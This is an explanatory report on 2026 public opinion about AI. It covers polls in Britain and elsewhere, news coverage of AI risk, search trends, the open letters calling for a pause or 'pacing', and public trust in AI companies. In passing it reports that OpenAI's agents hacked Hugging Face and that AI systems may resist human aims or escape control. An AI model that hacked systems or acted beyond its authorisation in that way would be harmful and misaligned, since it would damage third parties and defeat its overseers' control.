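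If people who are seldom online worry more about AI, online surveys in poorer countries, which also tend to over-represent city dwellers, will make those countries look more hopeful about it than they are. Brazil may be an example. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, but Latin America was one of the more positive regions in Ipsos's. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two firms asked different questions and Brazil could be more worried than the regional average.

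Online samples probably exaggerate the difference in concern between richer and poorer countries, but they can't be the whole explanation. Pew doesn't rely on online volunteers, and it also found little concern in India and Nigeria. Sampling also doesn't explain the results in Japan and South Korea, where nearly everyone is online.

### Britain

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed 3,510 randomly selected adults in June 2026 and found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the opposite and 43% thought the two were equal (ONS, 2026). Gallup's American figure for people who saw more risks was almost the same that year, but it had been just as high in 2023, whereas the British figure was 25% in August 2024. The share of Britons who didn't know fell from 10% to 5% between the two British surveys, which could explain some of the increase but not most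 of it.

In the same survey, 63% of 16-to-29-year-olds had used AI for work or education in the past year, compared with 3% of people aged 70 and over. Young people were also far more likely to expect AI to benefit them (47% compared with 16%). Yet the age groups did not differ in how many saw more risks than benefits. Using AI seems to go with finding it useful, but not necessarily with thinking it safe.

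British fears are also much like American ones. When the ONS asked people how AI could make their own lives worse, 81% chose difficulty telling whether news is fake, 77% chose the use of their data without consent, and 63% chose a greater chance of cybercrime. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), six in ten respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest.

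Far more people express concern about human survival when a pollster raises it than think of it themselves. In December 2025, 75% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, although only 29% were very concerned. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* has a better measure of how readily people think of this risk, taken the week Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Newspapers were running many warnings about human extinction, but only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. These figures had hardly changed since a poll earlier that year, so the summit coverage apparently had little effect on what came to mind.

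Most Britons support strict limits on superintelligence, according to a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Perrigo (2025) reported the poll in Time's *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*. According to BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. BGR's writer called a British ban futile because other countries would carry on, which respondents who supported a ban may not have considered.

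ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) also reports that 73% of respondents supported halting the quick development of superintelligence, 74% supported making Britain's AI safety institute a regulator and 71% supported a licensing system. Support varied by only three points, although the policies differ greatly in severity. Respondents may have been approving of control in general, as many American voters were when they backed a ban and then preferred safety rules to it.

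The best British evidence on regulation comes from a survey of 3,513 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran through a probability panel in November 2024. The survey concentrated on specific uses of AI in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023. This shows support for ordinary regulation of existing products, but respondents may not have had superintelligence in mind. King's College London found that about two thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

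AI is not a leading political issue in Britain. In August 2026 Ipsos asked 995 adults to name the most important issue facing the country, without showing them a list. Five people gave answers classed as "AI / Technology", while 24% named immigration and 16% the economy (Ipsos, *Issues Index August 2026*, 2026). A month earlier, Ipsos had counted both the most important issue and any others people mentioned. AI was not among the 11 most common answers, each of which was given by at least 11% of people (Ipsos, *Issues Index July 2026*, 2026).

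More people choose AI when a survey offers a list of issues, as is also true in the United States. In January 2026 YouGov asked 2,121 adults to choose up to three of the country's main problems from a list of 16, and 5% chose "Technology and AI", which put it 13th, just ahead of pensions. The share was 10% among people aged 18 to 24. YouGov (2026) also asked what the government was most focused on, and 8% chose technology and AI.

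| Question | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings more harm or risk than good, with "equal" as an option | 39% (Gallup, 2026) | 38% (ONS, June 2026) |
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 62% of likely voters (Cygnal, early 2026) | About 60% (King's College London, May 2026) |
| AI smarter than humans | 58% of voters oppose companies building it (Bryson Gillette, September 2026) | 60% favour a ban (YouGov for ControlAI, from BGR) |
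| Most important national problem or issue, in people's own words | Below 0.5% (Gallup, July 2026) | 0.5% (Ipsos, August 2026) |

Worry about AI could also be leading people to give more importance to other issues, such as employment. The share of adults who told ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, close to its highest level since the series began in 2022. ONS didn't ask why, and a weak job market unrelated to AI could also explain the rise.

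### The most important problem in 107 countries

Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name the most important problem facing their country. It interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country, by telephone or in person, and sorted their answers into categories. The economy ranked first, with a median of 23%, followed by work at 10%, politics at 8% and safety at 7%. None of the 12 categories in Gallup's report is for AI or technology, and the report gives no figure for AI in any country.

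Some people may still have mentioned AI, since worries about it could have been counted under work or under media, which fewer than 1% named. In the United States and Canada together, 16% gave an answer outside the 12 categories. AI is unlikely to account for much of that, because Americans hardly ever name technology when Gallup asks them this question.

AI could have made up only a small share of answers in other rich countries too. In high-income countries, the five largest themes had a combined median of 65% and the seven smaller categories 28%, which leaves about 7% for all other answers and for people who named no problem. Medians don't add up exactly, so 7% is a rough upper limit on AI's share. The environment and climate change, which people have debated for decades, had a median of only 3% worldwide.

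## News coverage, web searches and open letters

In 2016, about one Wall Street Journal article in 320 mentioned both AI and some kind of risk. By 2025 it was one in 13, and Shen (2026) found in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* that growth was sharpest after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But in studies that sort AI news by subject, extinction and loss of control make up a small part of the coverage. Those fears seem to have reached a wide audience mainly in bursts, when well-known people in the field published a warning.

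### AI in the news before ChatGPT

Newspapers used to treat AI mostly as a business story. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes a study of 399 articles in The Washington Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Most appeared in the business and technology sections, and the main theme was productivity and profit. In three German newspapers, 86% of 2,240 articles from 2016 to 2021 presented AI positively.

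Fear of losing control of AI predates chatbots. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about loss of control, along with hopes for healthcare. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that journalists wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. It analysed 208 articles that the same three American papers published in the year before generative AI took off. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

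### The share of AI news about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for 41 AI-related terms, covering January 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, to October 2024. They kept English-language articles from national news outlets and could download 42,853 of them, from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise each harmful effect, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

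Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several harms.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles describing a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election deception, weaker journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
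| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control, AI working against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all those the researchers downloaded. Economic harms appeared in more than three times as many. GPT-4o put about 15% of the test summaries in a clearly wrong category, so the 7.2% is approximate, but the gap between 7% and 51% is much too large for such errors to explain. A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not download paywalled articles, which probably excluded a lot of detailed reporting on technology.

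The same team got a much higher figure for AI safety when they used different categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), 20.0% of American articles about AI's harms covered "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". That category includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but also ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Both studies used the same news database and covered the same months, so the difference between 7% and 20% comes largely from what "safety" includes.

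Category names can mislead in other ways. Malicious use was the leading risk in right-leaning American outlets, at 43.1% of their articles on AI's harms, but some of those articles complained that the government was using AI to promote left-wing ideas. Someone who saw only the percentage might expect stories about hackers and biological weapons.

Right-leaning outlets also covered existential risk more often than left-leaning ones in the 27-country sample, by 9.1% to 6.8%. In the six-country study's American articles on AI safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable products. But in ABC's October 2026 poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. Coverage may have changed in the two years before the poll, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that people simply took this fear from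 the outlets on their own side.

Shen's study of The Wall Street Journal, which runs to the end of 2025, used software to group 7,787 articles into 18 recurring themes by which words appeared together. Shen kept the 14 themes that were clearly about AI's risks and compared their vocabulary with definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers. Several themes matched privacy, misuse or economic and environmental harm, but none matched the repository's category for AI system safety and failures.

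Loss of control was probably not distinctive or frequent enough in The Wall Street Journal to form a theme of its own, but the newspaper did not ignore the subject. One headline in the sample was about a "Godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction. The software may also have put some safety news under other themes. The theme it matched to misinformation was most prominent when the newspaper covered AI legislation, presidential orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments, none of which is mainly about false information.

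The rise to one article in 13 also overstates how much the newspaper wrote about AI's dangers. Shen counted any article with at least one AI term and one of 139 risk words, such as "fear" or "crisis", even if the two were unrelated. A report on a banking crisis that mentions a bank's AI software would count. Studies that count only articles about AI find far fewer. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* puts such articles at 0.9% of The New York Times' output and finds that business themes dominate worldwide.

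The mix of coverage had probably changed by 2026. Environmental harm made up only 1.9% of the articles up to October 2024, before data centres became a major election issue. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a study of 6,006 articles from 45 countries and territories by the media-analysis firm CARMA, described the first half of that year as a shift in AI's image from a productivity tool to strategic infrastructure. That description suggests more stories about political power and electricity, and it predates the warnings of September 2026.

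### Negative news in general

American news about AI is negative by international standards, but so is American news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two AI models to identify the moral of each story and classify its tone as positive, neutral or negative.

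After adjusting for differences between the models and their instructions, Piper and Pearman put the chance of a negative tone at 33.1% for North American articles about AI and between 12.8% and 14.7% for those in the other regions. North American articles on other subjects were more likely to be negative, at 40.8%.

North American stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers compared stories with a similar tone, so about two thirds of it was associated with the region's generally negative news. The gap could help explain why Americans worry more about AI than people in India do, but it doesn't explain why they worry more than people in Japan or South Korea, which the study didn't cover.

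### What search data can show

Google Trends scores run from 0 to 100 and are relative to a term's own peak. If a phrase scores 2 in August and 100 in September, its share of searches has risen fifty-fold, but the number of searches could have gone from 100 to 5,000 or from 100,000 to 5 million. Plotting a familiar term on the same chart can give a sense of scale. *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States* (Canback, 2026) plots AI alongside Taylor Swift and YouTube.

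The sharpest reported rise in searches about extinction came in September 2026. According to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, Google searches for whether AI will kill us all rose by more than 5,000% from the month before. The rise was so large partly because few people had searched for the phrase in August.

The article also reports that searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools each rose by more than 500%. It draws on a report by Nibble, a learning app with a commercial interest in finding that people want to learn new skills. Hannah Platts, a historian who works with Nibble, suggested that some of the interest might reflect a longing for a simpler life. A storm or a popular television series could also produce the same searches.

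The available estimates of absolute search numbers are poor. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* describes a study of 47 search terms by the marketing site VIP-Grinders, based on Google's tool for advertisers. According to the study, Americans searched for "superintelligence" 45,600 times a year, and for "Will AI take over the world" almost five times as often as for "Will AI take my job". This would reverse the pattern in polls, where far more people worry about jobs.

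However, the study's figures are inconsistent. It gives a national total of 1.13 million searches a year, including 1.08 million from California, New York and Texas. That leaves about 49,000 for the rest of the country, but the study attributes more than 54,000 to Wyoming and Vermont combined. Even if the ranking of phrases is right, someone worried about work is more likely to search for vacancies or training courses than to ask Google whether AI will take her job.

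Anyone tracking one exact search phrase will miss people who ask the same thing in different words. *Google Trends Data*, a guide from the OECD's AI policy website, explains that Google therefore offers "topics", which combine different spellings, languages and related words under a single heading. Topics catch more of the relevant searches but also more irrelevant ones.

Some movements in the index have no obvious cause. Interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and returned the next day to its earlier steady growth. Interest in news stories tends to fade gradually, so a rise that starts and stops on particular days looks more like automated searching or a change in Google's data than public worry. The September 2026 data is more convincing evidence of public interest because people had an obvious reason to search.

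### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The idea of a pause first reached a mass audience on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them, but none of the leading laboratories stopped training such systems.

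Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't ask for a pause or any other policy, which made it easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, as did Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of AI coverage in three newspapers, reports that comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were also common in all three.

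The third statement, published in October 2025, also came from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The proposed ban went further than the 2023 letter in having no end date, but it was narrower because it would not cover today's products or most AI research. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories included people from further outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

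In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was first on the list. The title referred to the speed of development rather than a halt. Because the signatories worked at the companies that build current AI systems, critics could not dismiss them as uninformed about those systems, as they could outsiders such as a prince or a retired engineer.

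Early that September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems under control, supported him publicly and put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%. Views on X count how often a post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read it was much smaller.

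Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He called for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. Under his plan, independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, which Anthropic promised to allow. Companies in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate their pace, and other countries, including China, would eventually join.

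According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei changed his mind because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face in July. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, since they could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks.

Other executives endorsed the essay within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to the independent evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

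Some critics who welcomed a slowdown objected to the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself whatever its leaders believe, so his case doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere.

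Amodei's proposal was milder than the 2023 letter, which had asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems. It was also closer to majority opinion, since most Americans want AI to slow down but few prefer a ban to safety rules. This may have helped it win support from executives, who could endorse "pacing" without promising to cancel any products.

### Whether attention lasted

The content analyses above don't count the stories that followed each of these five calls, so the evidence on how long attention lasted is indirect. General coverage of AI and risk did not return to its earlier level after 2023. The Wall Street Journal's figure was far higher in 2025 than before ChatGPT. But much of that growth would have happened without any open letter, because AI became a much larger part of the economy.

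The warnings of 2023 stayed on the political agenda for some months. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Britain's summit on AI safety followed in November. Politicians kept talking about extinction, but YouGov's polling during the summit showed that the British public did not think of it any more readily.

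There is even less evidence that the October 2025 statement changed which issues Americans were thinking about. AI was not among the leading answers in AP-NORC's open-ended poll that December or in Gallup's in January 2026. A statement can get plenty of coverage for a week without affecting how people answer these questions.

September 2026 drew much more attention. Searches rose enormously in relative terms, and 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. But a few weeks later, hardly anyone in the New York Times/Siena poll chose AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. People had apparently noticed the warnings without letting them affect their choice of candidate. However, most supporters of a slowdown had no candidate who made it a central promise, so voting is a demanding test of their concern.

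Attention could still last longer after September 2026 than it did after the earlier calls. The 2023 warnings were about systems that did not yet exist, whereas Amodei could point to a real attack by AI agents. Further incidents would give journalists reasons to return to the subject. The best test would be a weekly count of articles about extinction and loss of control, using the same outlets and definitions from 2023 onwards. If the count settles at a higher level after each peak than before it, the increase in attention is lasting. The annual totals in Shen's study cannot show this, because a single busy month could raise a whole year's figure.

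### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics of the 2023 letters thought they had received too much attention. A Nature editorial that June told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a similar complaint in a Guardian report from October 2023, in which an expert called doomsday warnings a distraction. Such critics worry that journalists, officials and voters will spend their limited time on a possible catastrophe instead of on biased software or surveillance.

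A second version of the complaint is about motives. An opinion article in Undark, an online science magazine, argues that AI companies give up much less by warning about a hypothetical disaster than by fixing the harms they already cause. A company that talks about extinction can seem responsible while its chatbot keeps spreading false information. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely, since people can benefit from warning about a real danger.

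Other critics say there is too little evidence for the extreme risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that AI systems that improve themselves or strategically resist human aims had never appeared in 60 years of research, while job losses and concentrated power were already visible. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. Less than a year later, Amodei cited early signs of self-improvement as a reason to slow down. He has an interest in making his company's technology sound powerful, but by then it was harder to argue that nothing like this had happened.

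Supporters of the warnings reply that society can deal with both kinds of risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point in answer to Nature. It adds that sensible risk management means acting on a lower probability when the possible disaster is larger. An airline investigates a small chance of engine failure without waiting for a crash, and it still deals with lost luggage. The essay's argument is about what people should do, which leaves open the factual question of whether attention to one risk actually reduces attention to another.

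*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

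The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Gilardi said public debate shouldn't be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work.

The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes a person care less about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about salience, because the researchers measured each concern separately, so participants could worry more about extinction without worrying less about other risks. A follow-up experiment could show people the same headlines and then ask which AI risk the government should tackle first. If the catastrophe headlines made people less likely to choose bias or job losses, that would be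 evidence of crowding out, even if their worry about those harms hadn't fallen.

The experiment also couldn't test effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but says it leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. Unlike a survey respondent, a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings on AI has to choose its subjects. To find out whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns in institutions, researchers would need to compare how committees, regulators and research funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings of 2023.

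News coverage offers little evidence that attention to extinction has displaced attention to AI's other harms. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of articles on AI's harms between 2022 and 2024, a period that included both 2023 open letters and Britain's safety summit. Even if all those articles had covered discrimination instead, its share would have risen from 13% to at most about 20%. A simple count of articles doesn't reflect the greater influence of front-page stories.

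American politics in the autumn of 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the distraction argument. Within two months of the biggest extinction scare so far, voters were deciding dozens of local contests about data centres, and campaigns were talking about electricity bills. Axios pointed out in September that Americans had turned against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Those complaints were still central to AI politics when Americans voted in November.

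## Which AI companies the public knows and trusts

By June 2026, 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Yet pollsters regularly ask the public to rate Anthropic, which makes Claude, or to say whether they trust its chief executive. Some of the answers must come from people who know nothing about the company, and pollsters treat those people differently, which can change how the companies rank.

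### Which names people recognise

Verasight asked 1,690 adults to tick the AI tools they had heard of from a list that named each product and usually its maker, such as "Claude (Anthropic)". As many ticked Grok as Claude, and far more ticked Google's Gemini. ChatGPT was already well known the summer before, when the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker, Wave 3* (2025) described its name recognition as "near universal".

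Far fewer people had used the less famous products. Among people who had heard of Claude, fewer than one in five had used it in the month before the survey, compared with about half for ChatGPT. So most of what people think of Anthropic must come from the news or other people.

In March, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology asked 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's online panel about companies instead of products. Their paper, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026), reports that at least 92% had heard of each of the five largest technology companies. The figure was 74% for OpenAI, 54% for the chipmaker Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI.

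| Company and product | Had heard of the product (Verasight, June 2026, adults) | Had used it in the past 30 days (Verasight, people who knew at least one AI tool) | Had heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues, March 2026, voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 90% | 45% | 74% |
| Google, Gemini | 83% | 46% | 96% |
| Meta, Meta AI | 67% | 11% | At least 92% |
| Microsoft, Copilot | 66% | 20% | At least 92% |
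| Anthropic, Claude | 51% | 9% | 47% |
| xAI, Grok | 51% | 8% | 15% |

Alvarez and colleagues added an invented company, Moros, to their list to see how often people ticked names they didn't know. Only 1.8% of voters claimed to have heard of it. If people who had never heard of Anthropic ticked its name at the same rate, its true recognition would be about 46% instead of 47%.

The check is worse at catching honest confusion, because the invented name "Moros" doesn't sound much like anything, whereas someone might half-recognise "Anthropic" because it resembles "philanthropic". Still, careless clicking can't easily explain the differences between real companies. Voters aged 18 to 30 were about 3 points more likely than those aged 65 or over to say they knew Moros, but 29 points more likely to say they knew DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

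How many people recognise a company in a poll can depend more on the name the pollster uses than on anything the company has done. Only 15% of voters had heard of "XAI", but 51% of adults ticked "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)" in Verasight's survey. The different samples and the three months between the surveys explain part of that gap, but surely not most of it. Some people also know ChatGPT but not OpenAI, and may not connect the chatbot with a story about OpenAI's agents hacking another company.

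People who have heard of Anthropic also differ from the country as a whole. Awareness was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no education beyond high school, and about 12 points higher among men than women. Awareness of Google showed no gaps this large. Favourable ratings of Anthropic from people who know it therefore partly reflect the views of educated Democrats.

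### Asking which company people trust most

In early May 2026, the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters, by text message and landline, which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. This is the most direct survey question on the subject. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10%, and the other seven companies together received 31%.

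Veleonis is a consultancy that advises clients on markets, politics and public opinion, so it has something to gain from finding that AI companies have a trust problem. The survey also predates the summer's incidents and September's warnings, so it shows public opinion of the companies before most Americans had much reason to compare their safety records.

The voters had no general difficulty naming a company. In the same survey, 54% chose Google as the one they trusted most for online search, 34% chose Apple for phone privacy and 30% chose Microsoft for productivity software. Google's share was 44 points lower for responsible AI than for search. People can judge a search engine by using it every day, but they have no similar way to judge whether a laboratory has tested a model properly before releasing it.

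Google's first place means little, because a question about the most trusted company favours well-known names. Suppose 100 voters have to choose between Google and Anthropic. All of them know Google, but only 50 know Anthropic. Of those 50, 30 trust Anthropic more and 20 trust Google more. The other 50 choose Google because they have never heard of Anthropic. Google therefore wins by 70 to 30, even though most of the voters who know both companies trust Anthropic more. Anthropic would need the votes of all 50 people who know it just to tie.

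Letting people choose "none" reduces this advantage. If 40 of the 50 voters who know only Google choose "none", the result is a tie at 30 each. There may have been a similar effect in co/efficient's survey, where some of the 59% would otherwise have picked the most familiar name. Google got only 10%, so it is reasonable to conclude that no company had a reputation for responsible AI among voters in general.

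The same bias affects consumer rankings. In YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), 33.7% of people who had recently used generative AI named ChatGPT as the tool they most preferred. But a user can prefer ChatGPT because it was the first chatbot she tried and still think its maker is reckless.

### Net trust and people with no opinion

Asking about each company separately avoids making people choose between them. Morning Consult does this every day, asking Americans how much they trust a brand to do the right thing. They can answer "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or say they don't know. Net trust is the share giving either of the first two answers minus the share giving either of the next two, so it works like net favourability. The table uses answers from March and April 2026. The last column counts only people who expressed an opinion.

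| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust, all adults | Net trust, people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +43 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | +40 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | +16 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +31 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | +12 |
| xAI | About 9% | 11% | 80% | About −2 | About −10 |

Among all adults, OpenAI has a net score of +9 (32% minus 23%) and Anthropic has +8 (17% minus 9%). But 55% of adults gave an opinion of OpenAI, and only 26% gave one of Anthropic. Among adults with an opinion, the net score is +16 for OpenAI (9 ÷ 55) and +31 for Anthropic (8 ÷ 26). Meta AI is level with Anthropic among all adults but 19 points behind it among those with an opinion.

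Because the published percentages are rounded, Anthropic's adjusted score could be anywhere from about +23 to +38. OpenAI's could be at most about +20, so Anthropic's is higher regardless of rounding.

People with no opinion of a brand pull its net trust score towards zero, which hides both trust and distrust among everyone else. This makes xAI's score of −2 look unremarkable, but Morning Consult calculates that 37% of the adults who are aware of xAI distrust it. By that measure, it is the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands the firm tracks in the United States, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

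The figures for all adults, most of whom have no view of Anthropic, are more useful for judging whether voters would mind a law that hurt the company. The last column is better for comparing how people who know both Anthropic and OpenAI see them, although even there different groups of people rated the two companies.

Neither column shows what the other 73% would think of Anthropic if they heard more about it. People who have formed an opinion of a little-known AI company are likely to be interested in AI, and Morning Consult found that the share with no opinion of a given brand was roughly 20 points higher among people who don't use AI. As Anthropic becomes better known, people forming an opinion of it for the first time may rate it less favourably.

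OpenAI's score in the yearly reputation survey by Axios and the polling firm Harris fell by 5.8 points between 2023 and 2024, to 71.8, one of the largest falls on the list. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) mentions the boardroom fight over Sam Altman's leadership in November 2023 and several later controversies. OpenAI was also becoming more widely known, so its score could have fallen because existing admirers changed their minds or because people who had just heard of it were less impressed.

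The public can also trust a company's product more than the company itself. Morning Consult put ChatGPT's net trust in the United States at +18, twice OpenAI's. People may find the chatbot useful and still distrust the business behind it, or they may associate the OpenAI name more with news stories than with getting help with an email.

Net trust in ChatGPT is low in the United States by world standards. It was 72.5 in India, 47.1 in South Korea and 21.0 in Japan, but 11.2 in Britain, 6.7 in Australia and 3.0 in Canada. Surveys generally find more concern about AI in the countries where trust is lower, with Japan the main exception. This pattern suggests that people's trust in an AI brand partly reflects how they feel about AI in general.

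### Reputations in 2026

Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th among the 100 companies in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll. The poll's design explains much of this gap, which is far wider than the one Morning Consult found among all adults.

In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst, and used the answers to find the 100 most visible companies. In February and early March, it asked a second sample to rate companies on six aspects of reputation. According to The Harris Poll (2026), each person rated two companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and about 325 people rated each company. People who had never heard of Anthropic therefore did not affect its score.

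The Harris ranking is closer to Morning Consult's last column than to its figures for all adults, and both the ranking and that column put Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has the better reputation among people who know it. Harris weighted the raters to resemble the American population in age and similar characteristics, but the weighting doesn't show how people who don't know Anthropic would rate it.

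The survey also shows opinions of AI companies becoming more partisan. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. Each party's score for a company probably came from about 150 people at most, so a 1-point gap could easily be 3 or 4 points, or nothing, while a 12-point gap is less likely to be due to chance.

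Morning Consult found the same movement in average net trust across ten leading AI brands. Among Democrats it fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Harris chief executive John Gerzema told Axios that the big technology companies had stood further to the left in the Harris survey for a decade, and that the AI companies had now shifted to the right, "with the exception of Anthropic".

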